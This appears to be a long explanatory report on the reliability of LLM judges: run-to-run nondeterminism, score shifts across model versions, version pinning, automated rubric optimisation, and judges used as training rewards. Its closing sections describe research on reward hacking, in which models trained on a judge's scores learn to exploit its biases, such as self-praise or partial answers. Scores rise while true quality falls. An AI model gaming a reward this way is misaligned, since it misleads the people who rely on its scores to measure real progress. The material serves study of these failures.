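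Code can remove some other cues before the judge sees them. Lukassen and colleagues recommend deleting model names, vote counts and claims about popularity, and Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same formatting. A reviewer can check these steps by reading the code, too. Padding and tone are harder to remove because they are part of the answer's wording. To remove an angry tone, the team would need another language model to rewrite the answer, and would then have to test whether the rewrite changed anything else.

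## The same prompt under repeated runs and new model versions

A judge prompt can yield different scores even if its text in the repository stays the same. The same model may reply differently to the same prompt, or the team or the provider may have replaced the model. A team can measure the first kind of variation and often remove it, but the effects of a new model are harder to deal with. In studies from 2026, replacing the model shifted average scores by up to 13% of the scale and left one judge giving almost every item the same score.

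### Why identical calls can differ

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number $\ell_k$ for every possible next token $k$, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the team usually sets in its code. Suppose a judge is about to write the score, and the only plausible tokens are "3", with a value of 2, and "4", with a value of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes 3 in 73% of runs, and two runs agree 61% of the time. At 0.5, it writes 3 in 88% of runs, and two runs agree 79% of the time. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest value, so the judge should write 3 every time.

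*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much run-to-run variation comes from temperature. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7, and eleven of them rescored 125 essays at zero. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated runs, depending on the judge. It hardly affected how low or high a judge scored overall, with no judge's mean moving by more than 9 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

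At a temperature of zero, one judge gave the same result on every run, but others still varied. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this variation occurs because a computer does not always add numbers in the same order, and the order can change the rounded total, as in the earlier example of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same prompt can produce different outputs on repeated runs mainly because the server's load varies. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are almost tied, the difference can decide which one the model writes. The lab rejects the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics chip finish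 their work in an unpredictable order, since a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same answer each time.

To measure the effect, the lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

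A judge that reasons for several hundred tokens before it gives a score has many more chances to vary between runs than one that returns five numbers, whose replies may well be too short to diverge. A different word early in the reasoning could lead to a different score, so asking a judge for its reasoning may make its verdicts less repeatable, even if it makes them better.

Making runs repeatable slows them down. In the lab's speed test, the best version of the new routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, a program for running open models. SGLang also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so a judge can repeat its replies even at a temperature above zero.

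A team can instead score each item several times and take the average. If $\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}$ is the variance between essays and $\sigma^2_{\text{rep}}$ the variance between repeated scores of one essay, Sunkavalli measures the dependability of an average of $k$ scores as

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rep}}/k}.$$

Across the whole panel, the two variances were 13,716 and 1,877, which gives a dependability of 0.88 for one call and 0.96 for the average of three. But averaging doesn't correct a judge that is 100 points too harsh. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored. On three of the four sets, even the best judge, with three calls averaged, came no closer to the human scores than the two people came to each other.

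With a fixed seed and fixed arithmetic, one run per item is enough to test the judge, but it remains an opaque learned component.

### How a new version can change the scores

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, study what happens when a team keeps the prompt and replaces the model. They have in mind automated research systems, in which a judge scores research proposals and a newer model takes over as judge when one appears. They describe judge version $v$ as a function that gives proposal $x$ the score

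$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v\big).$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments of the proposal on criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights $w_v$ determine how much each criterion counts, $b_v$ raises or lowers every total, and the increasing function $g_v$ turns the total into a score. Nobody can observe $z$ or $w_v$ directly. The equation is a way to classify changes in the scores, and Zhang and Yang don't claim that it describes how the network works internally.

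If only $b_v$ changes, every proposal's total moves by the same amount and the order stays the same. The team can correct for the shift by scoring some items with both versions and working out how old scores correspond to new ones.

If $w_v$ changes, the order can change too. Suppose the old version computes 0.7 × soundness + 0.3 × novelty, and the new one computes 0.4 × soundness + 0.6 × novelty.

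| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

A scored higher than B under the old judge but scores lower under the new one. B and C used to have the same score and are now three points apart, so no formula can compute the new scores from the old ones alone. The team has to rescore everything or keep the old judge.

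If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, proposals with different totals get the same score. Zhang and Yang call this a loss of resolution and advise against using such a judge. No correction can recover the differences because the scores no longer contain them.

The prompt can be identical in all three cases. A rubric that lists soundness and novelty but asks for one overall score leaves the weights $w_v$ to the model. If a team asked for two separate scores and combined them in Python with fixed weights, a reviewer could read the weights, though the scores would still come from the model. Scoring each criterion in its own call also helps keep the scores independent. When Sunkavalli had six low-cost judges do this for five criteria, the unexplained correlation between the criteria fell by about half.

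### Three replacements within one model family

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They identified each model by a hash, a fingerprint computed from its files, so the weights could not have changed unnoticed between runs. The items were 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions, with soundness scores and flaws recorded by human reviewers. Forty-eight of these, including 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, formed an anchor set, a fixed collection of items of known quality. Zhang and Yang fixed the prompts, settings and analysis for each stage before collecting any scores.

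The table expresses the shifts as multiples of the scores' standard deviation. The last column shows the average difference between the judge's scores for the sound and flawed anchor proposals, also in standard deviations.

| Old and new judge | Shift on the anchor set | Shift on the larger pool | Gap between sound and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 |
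| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, may be zero | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 |

The change between Qwen versions is mostly a shift in scale. The new version scores proposals about half a point higher on average and separates sound from flawed ones better. With at least 40 proposals drawn at random from the pool, a simple linear correction typically removes more than three-quarters of the difference in means, but it accounts for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

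Zhang and Yang take this as a sign that the version change affected proposals differently. For Qwen, much of the remaining variation is probably noise. When they ran both versions again, the changes in individual scores correlated at only 0.25 with those from the first run. The new version did reorder the proposals somewhat, replacing 37% of the top 30%, compared with 24% to 29% when they reran either version.

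The evidence for reordering is much stronger for Gemma, where the same correlation was 0.81. It is uncertain whether Gemma 4 is stricter overall, because the shift on the anchor set isn't significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the interval on the pool includes zero. But the average is small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they rated highest.

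This looks like an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the five other judges. The new version may therefore be the best judge in the study and still make old and new scores impossible to compare. That is a problem for a team that wants to compare new results with a year of old scores, though a team that only wants good verdicts should welcome the change.

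Qwen is a counterexample to what Zhang and Yang describe as a common planning assumption, that newer judges are stricter. They also used the same prompt with two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchor set and 0.73 on the pool, while DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one. Even for a single pair of models, a difference found on one kind of material may not hold on another, since Qwen's shift was too small to detect when the two versions graded Python code.

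### Specific explanations with the same score

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although it has the same number of weights as version 3.1 and appears from its version number to be a minor update. It had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals, which matters more than the apparent leniency of its higher mean score.

Zhang and Yang also report that the update replaced 59% of the top 30% of proposals. This is much weaker evidence of the failure than the 93%, which isn't affected by the following problems. Their comparison with repeated runs implies a replacement rate of about 34%, and they don't explain the difference. Mistral 3.1 was so noisy that a second run replaced 38% of its own selection. With 86% of pairs tied under the new version, the selection also depends heavily on how the surrounding code breaks ties. Picking 30% of the proposals at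 random would replace about 70% of the old selection.

Zhang and Yang checked 252 replies and found no sign of a formatting fault, such as a parser reading the wrong number. The parser had no failures, the replies were of ordinary length, and the model did not repeat itself. Before each score, the judge had written an explanation specific to the proposal. Pairs of explanations shared, on average, less than 5% of their three-word sequences.

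Low overlap shows that the explanations differ, but not whether they are right. A separate test, in which the judge listed a proposal's defects without scoring it, gives better evidence of that. Mistral 3.2 listed an average of 8.75 defects for flawed proposals and 8.0 for sound ones, while version 3.1 listed fewer for flawed proposals (11.7) than for sound ones (12.5). The newer model was, if anything, slightly better at finding faults, but it failed at turning its assessment into a score.

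Someone who audited Mistral 3.2 by reading a sample of its explanations would probably have approved it, because each explanation looks reasonable next to its score. The fault appears only across many scores. Programmers can often debug code by reading a trace, a record of the steps that produced the output. A judge's explanation is more text from the same model, and the score need not follow from it, even though it reads like a trace. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) warns that such explanations may be flawed, and that people who check a model's labels tend to accept them too readily.

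Explanations still have some value. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the old and new explanations for each proposal, and the change in how favourable the explanations were overall correlated with the change in the proposal's score (0.62 to 0.69). But Qwen 3.6 named 0.77 more defects per proposal than Qwen 3.5 and still gave higher scores, so a reviewer who compared only the lists of defects would have predicted a stricter judge.

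The failure also depended on the wording. When Zhang and Yang rephrased the rubric without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of Mistral 3.2's scores on the anchor set rose from 0.31 to 0.53. That was still well below version 3.1's, which was 0.94 with the original wording and 0.87 with the rephrased one. Lowering the temperature to zero did not help. On 48 pieces of Python code, by contrast, version 3.2 used the scale normally, giving its most common score only 31% of the time, though it scored much more generously than version 3.1.

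The original rubric was therefore adequate for Mistral 3.1, the two Qwen models and the two Gemma models, but not for Mistral 3.2. Nobody could have found the problem by reading the rubric, because it appeared only when Mistral 3.2 judged one kind of material.

### Giving both versions the same facts

The versions may disagree because the newer one was trained on more information. Its training data may include the published paper behind a proposal, or cover the methods more thoroughly. If so, the two versions could be applying the same standard to different information, and a team could restore the old scores by putting the missing information in the prompt.

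Zhang and Yang tested this with the Qwen and Gemma pairs. They gave both versions the same list of neutral facts about each proposal, for example that the researchers planned to evaluate their method on four named datasets. As a control, they gave both versions a list of general facts about the field, such as a definition of reinforcement learning. If missing knowledge caused the gap, only the specific facts should have reduced it.

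| Facts added to the prompt | Gap between Qwen versions | Gap between Gemma versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Facts about the proposal | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| General facts about the field | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The irrelevant facts reduced the gap more than the relevant ones did, but the difference could be due to chance. Any effect the lists had came from making the prompt longer or changing its form. Combining both pairs, Zhang and Yang can rule out that the relevant facts reduced the gap by more than 0.14 standard deviations.

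Zhang and Yang deliberately kept the lists neutral, so the lists mentioned only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had identified. The test shows that background facts don't restore agreement, but it doesn't show that a full expert analysis would also fail to. Lists of specific defects, which covered 29% of the flaws, narrowed the gap for Qwen, but not when Zhang and Yang repeated the test on Mistral.

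A difference in knowledge may also explain a small part of the gap. Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals by title, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. The versions disagreed somewhat more about proposals the model recognised. The specific facts removed most of this extra disagreement, but the general facts did not. Zhang and Yang call this their weakest finding because the recognised proposals were also older and better.

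The versions differed more clearly in how they responded to false criticism. When a sound proposal came with a list of defects from a different one, Qwen 3.5 lowered the proposal's score by 0.95 points on average and Qwen 3.6 by only 0.30. So an update can also change how much irrelevant text in the prompt affects the judge's scores, and a team that measured this bias in the old version would have to measure it again in the new one.

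### Five version changes in essay scoring

Sunkavalli's essay study tested hosted models, the kind most teams use. The 977 essays were written as practice for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Evaluators on public correction websites had scored them under the official rubric, which awards up to 200 points for each of five skills. All twelve LLM judges ran on Amazon's Bedrock service and received the same prompt, based on that rubric.

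The judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores any constant difference in scores, so a team that chose its judge by this measure would not notice that one was 200 points harsher than another.

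Severity matters most where there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, essays that the human evaluators passed but Amazon's Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the collection. After Sunkavalli adjusted Nova Lite's scores using 100 human-scored essays, this share fell to 10%, but another 16% of the essays now passed when they should have failed.

The study included five changes from an older to a newer model, and all five shifted severity by more than chance would explain.

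| Old and new judge | Change in mean score (0–1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Claude Sonnet first became more lenient and then much stricter. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its students' average drop by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if their writing hadn't changed. The move from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 is a generational change, larger than an ordinary update, but the largest shifts in the table come from other pairs.

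The usual measure of agreement with human scores changed clearly in four of the study's five cases, sometimes for the better. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction that version changes would shift severity but leave agreement the same. A team that regularly compares its judge with human scores therefore has a fair chance of noticing a new version. Without human scores, a team has to find another way, such as having both versions score the same essays.

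Because these results come from hosted services, Sunkavalli can't tell whether a shift came from the weights or from the software that runs them. According to Sunkavalli's own records, the study plan predates every recorded call, but no independent party has confirmed when it was written. Neither limitation casts much doubt on the size of the shifts, which anyone can recompute from the released scores. A school would experience the same drop whether the weights or the software had changed.

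During the study, the provider of Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges, reclassified it as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. The model had already scored the Portuguese essays, but it returned no response for any of the 12 essays Sunkavalli used to check whether each judge had changed, and the study has no English scores from it.

### The GPT-4o case

In the most alarming report, the model's name did not change. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o to judge a software agent that chose among eleven ways of answering questions. After each comparison, the agent increased the weight of the chosen method if its answer had won and reduced it otherwise. Liu measured how strongly practice on one type of task affected the weights the agent later settled on for another. On this measure, zero means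 no effect, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong.

In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18, and none was below 0.73. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same settings and the same dated model version (August 2024), and all eight runs gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

That is an inference, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Liu reached GPT-4o through a third-party reseller, which could have changed how requests were handled or which model was supplied. The exact zeros are also suspicious. Every win or loss should alter the agent's weights, and the agent picks its methods partly at random, so two rounds of practice should hardly ever end with identical weights. A fault that stopped the verdicts from reaching the agent would explain the zeros much better than a change in GPT-4o's preferences.

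On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment again with the same dated version of the model through a different service. The strong effect returned, with averages of 1.25 and 1.01 for two variants of the agent and no zeros in ten runs. If OpenAI had updated the model, it would have had to undo the update or apply it to only one of the services. Liu in one place calls this rerun a replication through the official API, but also lists the lack of an official replication among the paper's limitations.

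The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI altered a dated model, but better evidence that a team can keep the same prompt and model name and still get opposite results within weeks, without being able to find out why. Liu could only run the experiment again, whereas an engineer working on ordinary software could compare the two versions of the program.

### What pinning a version settles

A defender of prompts as code can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that ordinary programs also break when someone updates the software they depend on. Programmers deal with this by pinning, which means recording the exact version of each library and installing only that version. A team can pin its judge the same way, and then an unchanged prompt should keep its meaning.

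How well this works depends on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the team can only request a version by name. Sunkavalli points out that some names are aliases that the provider can redirect to another version. Dated names are better, and Zhang and Yang used them for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But they don't count these models as frozen, because the provider can still change how it runs them. The service also rejected their setting for temperature, which strongly affects repeatability, so they had to use the provider's default.

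A provider can also withdraw a pinned model. Dietz and colleagues note that providers may retire old versions or update models without notice, and conclude that researchers need to revalidate their judges regularly. Unlike a pinned Python library, which a programmer can copy and install years later, a pinned hosted model is usable only while the provider offers it. When Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4, the prompt was unchanged but could no longer be run on that model.

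A forced replacement may be worse than an ordinary update, because the team may have to switch to another company's model. Zhang and Yang found that switching families among their six open judges replaced 40% to 77% of the proposals in the top 30%. Even switching from Qwen 3.6 to Gemma 4, both current at the time, shifted the average by 0.82 standard deviations.

Storing a copy of a model's open weights solves most of these problems, and the team can check the files' hash before each run. It can reproduce old verdicts exactly if it also fixes the seed, uses routines whose results don't depend on batch size, and keeps the same surrounding software and type of chip. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different chip or library version can still change the results. The drawbacks are slower runs, the work of operating the model, and giving up any judge whose maker does not release its weights.

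If a team pins everything that gives the prompt its meaning, the same text will keep the same meaning over time, which answers one of the four questions about reviewable code in the prompt's favour. But pinning doesn't help anyone work out what that meaning is. A pinned judge is just as sensitive to wording as before, and keeps any preference for the first answer or for a cheerful tone. A team that had pinned Mistral 3.2 for scoring proposals would have kept a judge that gives nearly all of them the same score.

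Pinning also means missing out on improvements, and the team would have been wrong to keep Gemma 3 when Gemma 4 agreed much better with human reviewers. Dietz and colleagues worry that a judge based on an outdated model may fail to recognise new search engines that are better than anything it was tested on. The longer a team keeps a judge, the more likely this becomes, so most teams will eventually have to change versions.

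Pinning also lets a colleague review a change of model version and object to it, because the change appears as a one-line edit, such as "3.1" becoming "3.2". An unpinned model can change without anyone editing a file. But the colleague can't judge the change from that line alone, since the same kind of edit could shift every score by half a point, as with Qwen, or leave almost every proposal with the same score, as with Mistral. To tell which, the reviewer needs scores from both versions on the same items. Zhang and Yang propose an anchor-set check of about 200 calls for this purpose, and Sunkavalli could detect four of the five essay shifts with 20 essays.

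## Judge prompts written by machines or used as training rewards

In automated research, a language model may write the judge prompt, and the judge's scores may determine what another model does next. Both practices make the prompt harder to review. A search program can try dozens of edits to the prompt and keep one that works without anyone knowing why. A model trained on a judge's scores will learn to do whatever the judge rewards, including things the prompt doesn't mention.

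### Where the judge sits

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs by trial and error. A language model rewrites blocks of code that the user has marked, and an evaluation program supplied by the user runs and scores each version. For qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity, the user can also add criteria for a language model to grade. The evaluation program still measures how well the new code works.

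The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and academic collaborators introduced in 2024, depends on a judge to assess the papers it produces. Language models propose ideas, write experiments and draft a paper. Ordinary software runs the experiments but cannot assess the paper's quality. An automated reviewer, a language model with a conference's reviewing guidelines in its prompt, scores the paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

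*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes test problems for other AI agents and revises them over ten rounds to make them harder. Because an agent can make any test harder by making it impossible, each round has to pass two checks. Code runs the agent's own reference solution and rejects the test if the solution scores below 0.9. LLM judges then decide whether the test is valid, correct, feasible and useful. In one case, a judge flagged that supposedly neutral evidence files revealed the answers, a flaw that running the reference solution could not have detected. But the same model, Muse Spark 1.1, writes the tests, grades the answers and reviews the tests, so it may miss the same problems in all three roles.

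In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge scores a model's answers during training, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

| System | What code does | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Runs and scores each program | Optional qualities such as simplicity |
| The AI Scientist | Runs the experiments | The paper's scores and the recommendation |
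| Test-writing agent | Runs the reference solution and keeps the hardest approved version | Grades for answers, and whether the test is sound |
| Rubric-based reinforcement learning | Weights the criteria and adds them up | Whether an answer meets each criterion |

Where code can do the checking, using an LLM judge instead can make training less effective. In another experiment, Li and colleagues produced conversations for training a small coding model and kept only those of suitable difficulty, which they measured by running solutions against tests. Training raised the model's average on three coding benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. When an LLM judge assessed the solutions instead, the average rose only to 25.0, and the model did worse on one benchmark than before training.

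### Prompt optimisation

A team can also let a program search for a better judge prompt. A language model proposes edits, software scores each edited prompt against human labels, and the program keeps the best version. If $F(p)$ is the agreement between people and a judge with prompt $p$, and $Q_t$ is the set of edited prompts in round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = \underset{p\,\in\,\{p_t\}\cup Q_t}{\arg\max}\; F(p).$$

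In each round, the program selects by score from the current prompt and edited versions of it. The best score therefore can't fall, provided the program stores each prompt's score and doesn't measure it again. A reviewer can prove this from the code without knowing anything about the edits.

Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, used this kind of search to improve a judge rubric for HelpSteer2, the dataset that v1 scored. Their handwritten starting rubric was fuller than v1 and described every score level for each of the five criteria. In each round, a model read a batch of graded examples and wrote a critique of the rubric, which guided the next edits. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which compares the order in which the judge and people place the answers, and averaged it over the five criteria. The table gives averages over six judge models.

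| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Handwritten starting rubric | 0.555 |
| One rewrite, no feedback | 0.476 |
| Best of 5 rewrites, no feedback | 0.546 |
| Repeated edits, keeping one new version per round | 0.610 |
| Repeated edits, keeping the best old and new versions | 0.674 |

The second row suggests that rubrics are hard to improve just by reading them. A language model that rewrote the rubric without seeing any results made it worse on average, and with one judge the correlation ended at 0.18. The best of 15 such rewrites averaged only 0.518. Human experts might do better, but Acharya and colleagues didn't test them.

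The 0.674 is probably too high, because the same 400 answers were used to choose the rubric and to measure it. With 400 answers, a rank correlation near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.03. A program that picked the highest-scoring of 40 equally good rubrics, with independent errors of that size, would overestimate that rubric's correlation by about 0.065. That is just over half the reported gain of 0.119, so much of the gain is probably real.

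### Could a reader tell why the new clauses help?

Acharya and colleagues found four main additions in the optimised rubric:

1. Complexity and verbosity are "descriptive only", so a low score on them must not lower the overall score.
2. Before giving a 3, the judge must name a specific central claim that is clearly wrong. If it can't, it must give a 4.
3. The judge works through four questions in order, about topic, understanding of the task, correctness and specific flaws. Each step sets a minimum score.
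4. An answer can earn the top overall score in either of two ways, through high marks on helpfulness, correctness and coherence or through a high average.

All four are clear, and a reader can see a sensible purpose in each. The first even settles v1's ambiguity about verbosity.

It is much harder to say which of the additions raised the correlation. The second seems meant to make the judge less harsh. Uniform harshness doesn't affect a correlation, so the clause can help only by raising the scores of some answers and not others, and a reader can't tell from the text which ones. The fourth concerns the overall score, which isn't among the five that Acharya and colleagues averaged, so it can have helped only by influencing the other scores in the same reply.

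Acharya and colleagues call these mechanisms specific and interpretable. The instructions in the clauses are both, but the team reports no test in which it deleted one clause at a time and reran the judge. Without that test, it's unknown whether all four clauses help or only one does.

Another of their experiments shows that a clause can become less effective even when its text stays the same. They added seven fixed rules to a prompt for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. One told the model to escalate any text that mentioned a film or movie, which conflicted with the accuracy score that the search was maximising. When their software blocked edits to the rules, the wording survived in every version, but the model's compliance with the escalation rule fell from 96.5% to 66.8% because the search had changed the text around it. A reviewer looking at the diff would have seen no change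 to the rule. Telling the search program not to edit the rules, instead of blocking edits, protected the escalation rule even less.

### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Li and colleagues also tried to teach a judge to recognise good academic writing. They removed a section from a published paper, had a model write a replacement, and asked a judge to choose the better version. Without rubrics, the judge preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. With rubrics from a prompt that GPT-5.6 wrote, it preferred the model's section every time.

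They then optimised a prompt that generates a separate rubric for each missing section, aiming to maximise the judge's mark for the human section minus its mark for the model's. They used only 52 examples, from eight papers for training and five for validation, and ran seven iterations. On the validation papers, the average gap went from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76. The human sections' average mark rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

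The early rubrics were checklists of everything in the paper. They rewarded the model for summarising the whole paper in one section and penalised human authors for leaving things out. The later rubrics rewarded selection, concision and details that belonged in the section. Because editors can read the rubrics, they can assess this change, and many would agree with it.

However, the experiment assumes that the human section is always better. A rubric that detects whether a human wrote a section would score just as well as one that detects quality. Li and colleagues instructed the optimiser to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but a language model may not follow that instruction. Validation on new papers can't rule out the problem either, because signs of machine authorship would appear in those papers too. To rule it out, human readers would have to compare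 sections without knowing who wrote them.

### When the better-looking rubric is worse

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can pick the better of two rubrics. They took rubrics from three public benchmarks and had a language model add a plausible but harmful criterion to each. Two other models then tried to identify the better rubric, either from the rubrics themselves or from answers written to satisfy each one.

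| Model making the comparison | Accuracy from the rubric texts | Accuracy from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.72, 0.40, 0.38 | 0.84, 0.91, 0.73 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.36, 0.15, 0.34 | 0.77, 0.76, 0.65 |

Five of the six results from the texts are below the 50% expected from random guessing. The models probably treated the extra criterion as a sign of thoroughness. In one of the paper's examples, comparing the texts favoured one rubric, but the other led to the better answer, which correctly stated that two objects both weigh 1 kg.

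The readers in this test were two fairly cheap language models, and the harmful criteria were designed to look reasonable. A human expert might do much better, although the paper suggests that experts struggle with such comparisons too. The result matters most for automated research, where a model may well review the rubric.

Some faults, though, are easy to find by reading the text, without running a judge. In another example, the rubric for a question about a capital city has three equally weighted criteria, one for the correct answer and two for style. A wrong answer in the right style scores 2/3, while the plain correct answer, "Canberra", scores 1/3.

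*Rubrics on Trial* proposes testing each new criterion on two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it no longer does. For the second, the model writes the best answer it can while ignoring the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. The criterion enters the rubric only if the answer that meets it is better in both pairs. For example, the question might be which of three numbers is prime, and the criterion might require at least two separate steps of reasoning. Deleting the steps from a good answer leaves it without any justification, which makes the criterion seem essential. But adding a second step to a good one-step answer doesn't improve it, so the criterion fails. The method's weakness is that another language model decides which answer is better.

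### Why optimisation enlarges the bias

The judge's own biases matter more once a program or a model is trying to raise its scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score for an answer $y$ as a sum of three parts:

$$J(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $b$ is what the judge's biases add or subtract, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

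Suppose a program keeps the highest-scoring of ten answers, and each score is the sum of quality, bias and noise. These vary independently between answers, with normal distributions and standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively. On average, the winner scores 1.88 above the mean, but only 1.26 of that is quality, while bias and noise add 0.31 each. Rescoring the winner many times would average out the noise but not the bias.

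Training repeats this selection thousands of times. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, the judge scores them, and the software makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If a small training step raises each answer's probability in proportion to its score, the average quality and average bias change as follows:

$$\Delta \bar q \propto \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,b), \qquad \Delta \bar b \propto \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,b).$$

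The noise averages out because it is unrelated to the answer. Early in training, the model's answers differ a lot in quality, so $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is large and quality rises. Once most answers are about as good as the model can make them, $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is small and training mainly increases the bias. If the features the judge favours also make answers worse, the covariance is negative, and quality starts to fall when the covariance exceeds $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ in magnitude, even though the judge's scores can keep rising.

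Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as growth in the bias in a judge's score while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers normally can't observe bias and quality separately, so the team introduced a known bias. One judge scored answers normally, and a second added 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The team trained a small Qwen model on the combined score, using four kinds of bias and two datasets.

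In six of the eight settings, the combined score kept rising while the normal score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, training with the normal judge raised the model's result from 42.8 to 47.4, but adding a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The model began to exploit the bias anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and earlier when the favoured feature tended to occur in good answers. This agrees with the formula, in which a positive covariance makes the bias grow faster. The bonus was large and artificial, and the "normal" score also came from an LLM judge, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how common it is.

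### What grew during training

Two other studies used ordinary judges and compared them with stronger ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge gives a yes or no verdict $g_k$ on each criterion, and code combines the verdicts with weights $w_k$ from the rubric. When all the weights are positive, as they were here, the reward is

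$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The cheap training judge was GPT-4o-mini. At regular intervals, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers by the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific questions. Toward the end of training, most of the model's apparent progress was false, at least by the panel's standard. The panel can be wrong too, but its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

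A better training judge helps but doesn't solve the problem. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria, which many teams would find acceptable. But that figure came from ordinary answers, and training steered the model being trained toward answers that the judge got wrong. An anchor set of old answers wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the prompt and judge version didn't change and its scores would have stayed roughly the same. To detect the problem, a team has to check the judge on the new answers.

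The number of mistakes grew during training, but the kinds of mistake hardly changed. In 36% of 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria, the answer met only part of the requirement. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was about the right subject but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions.

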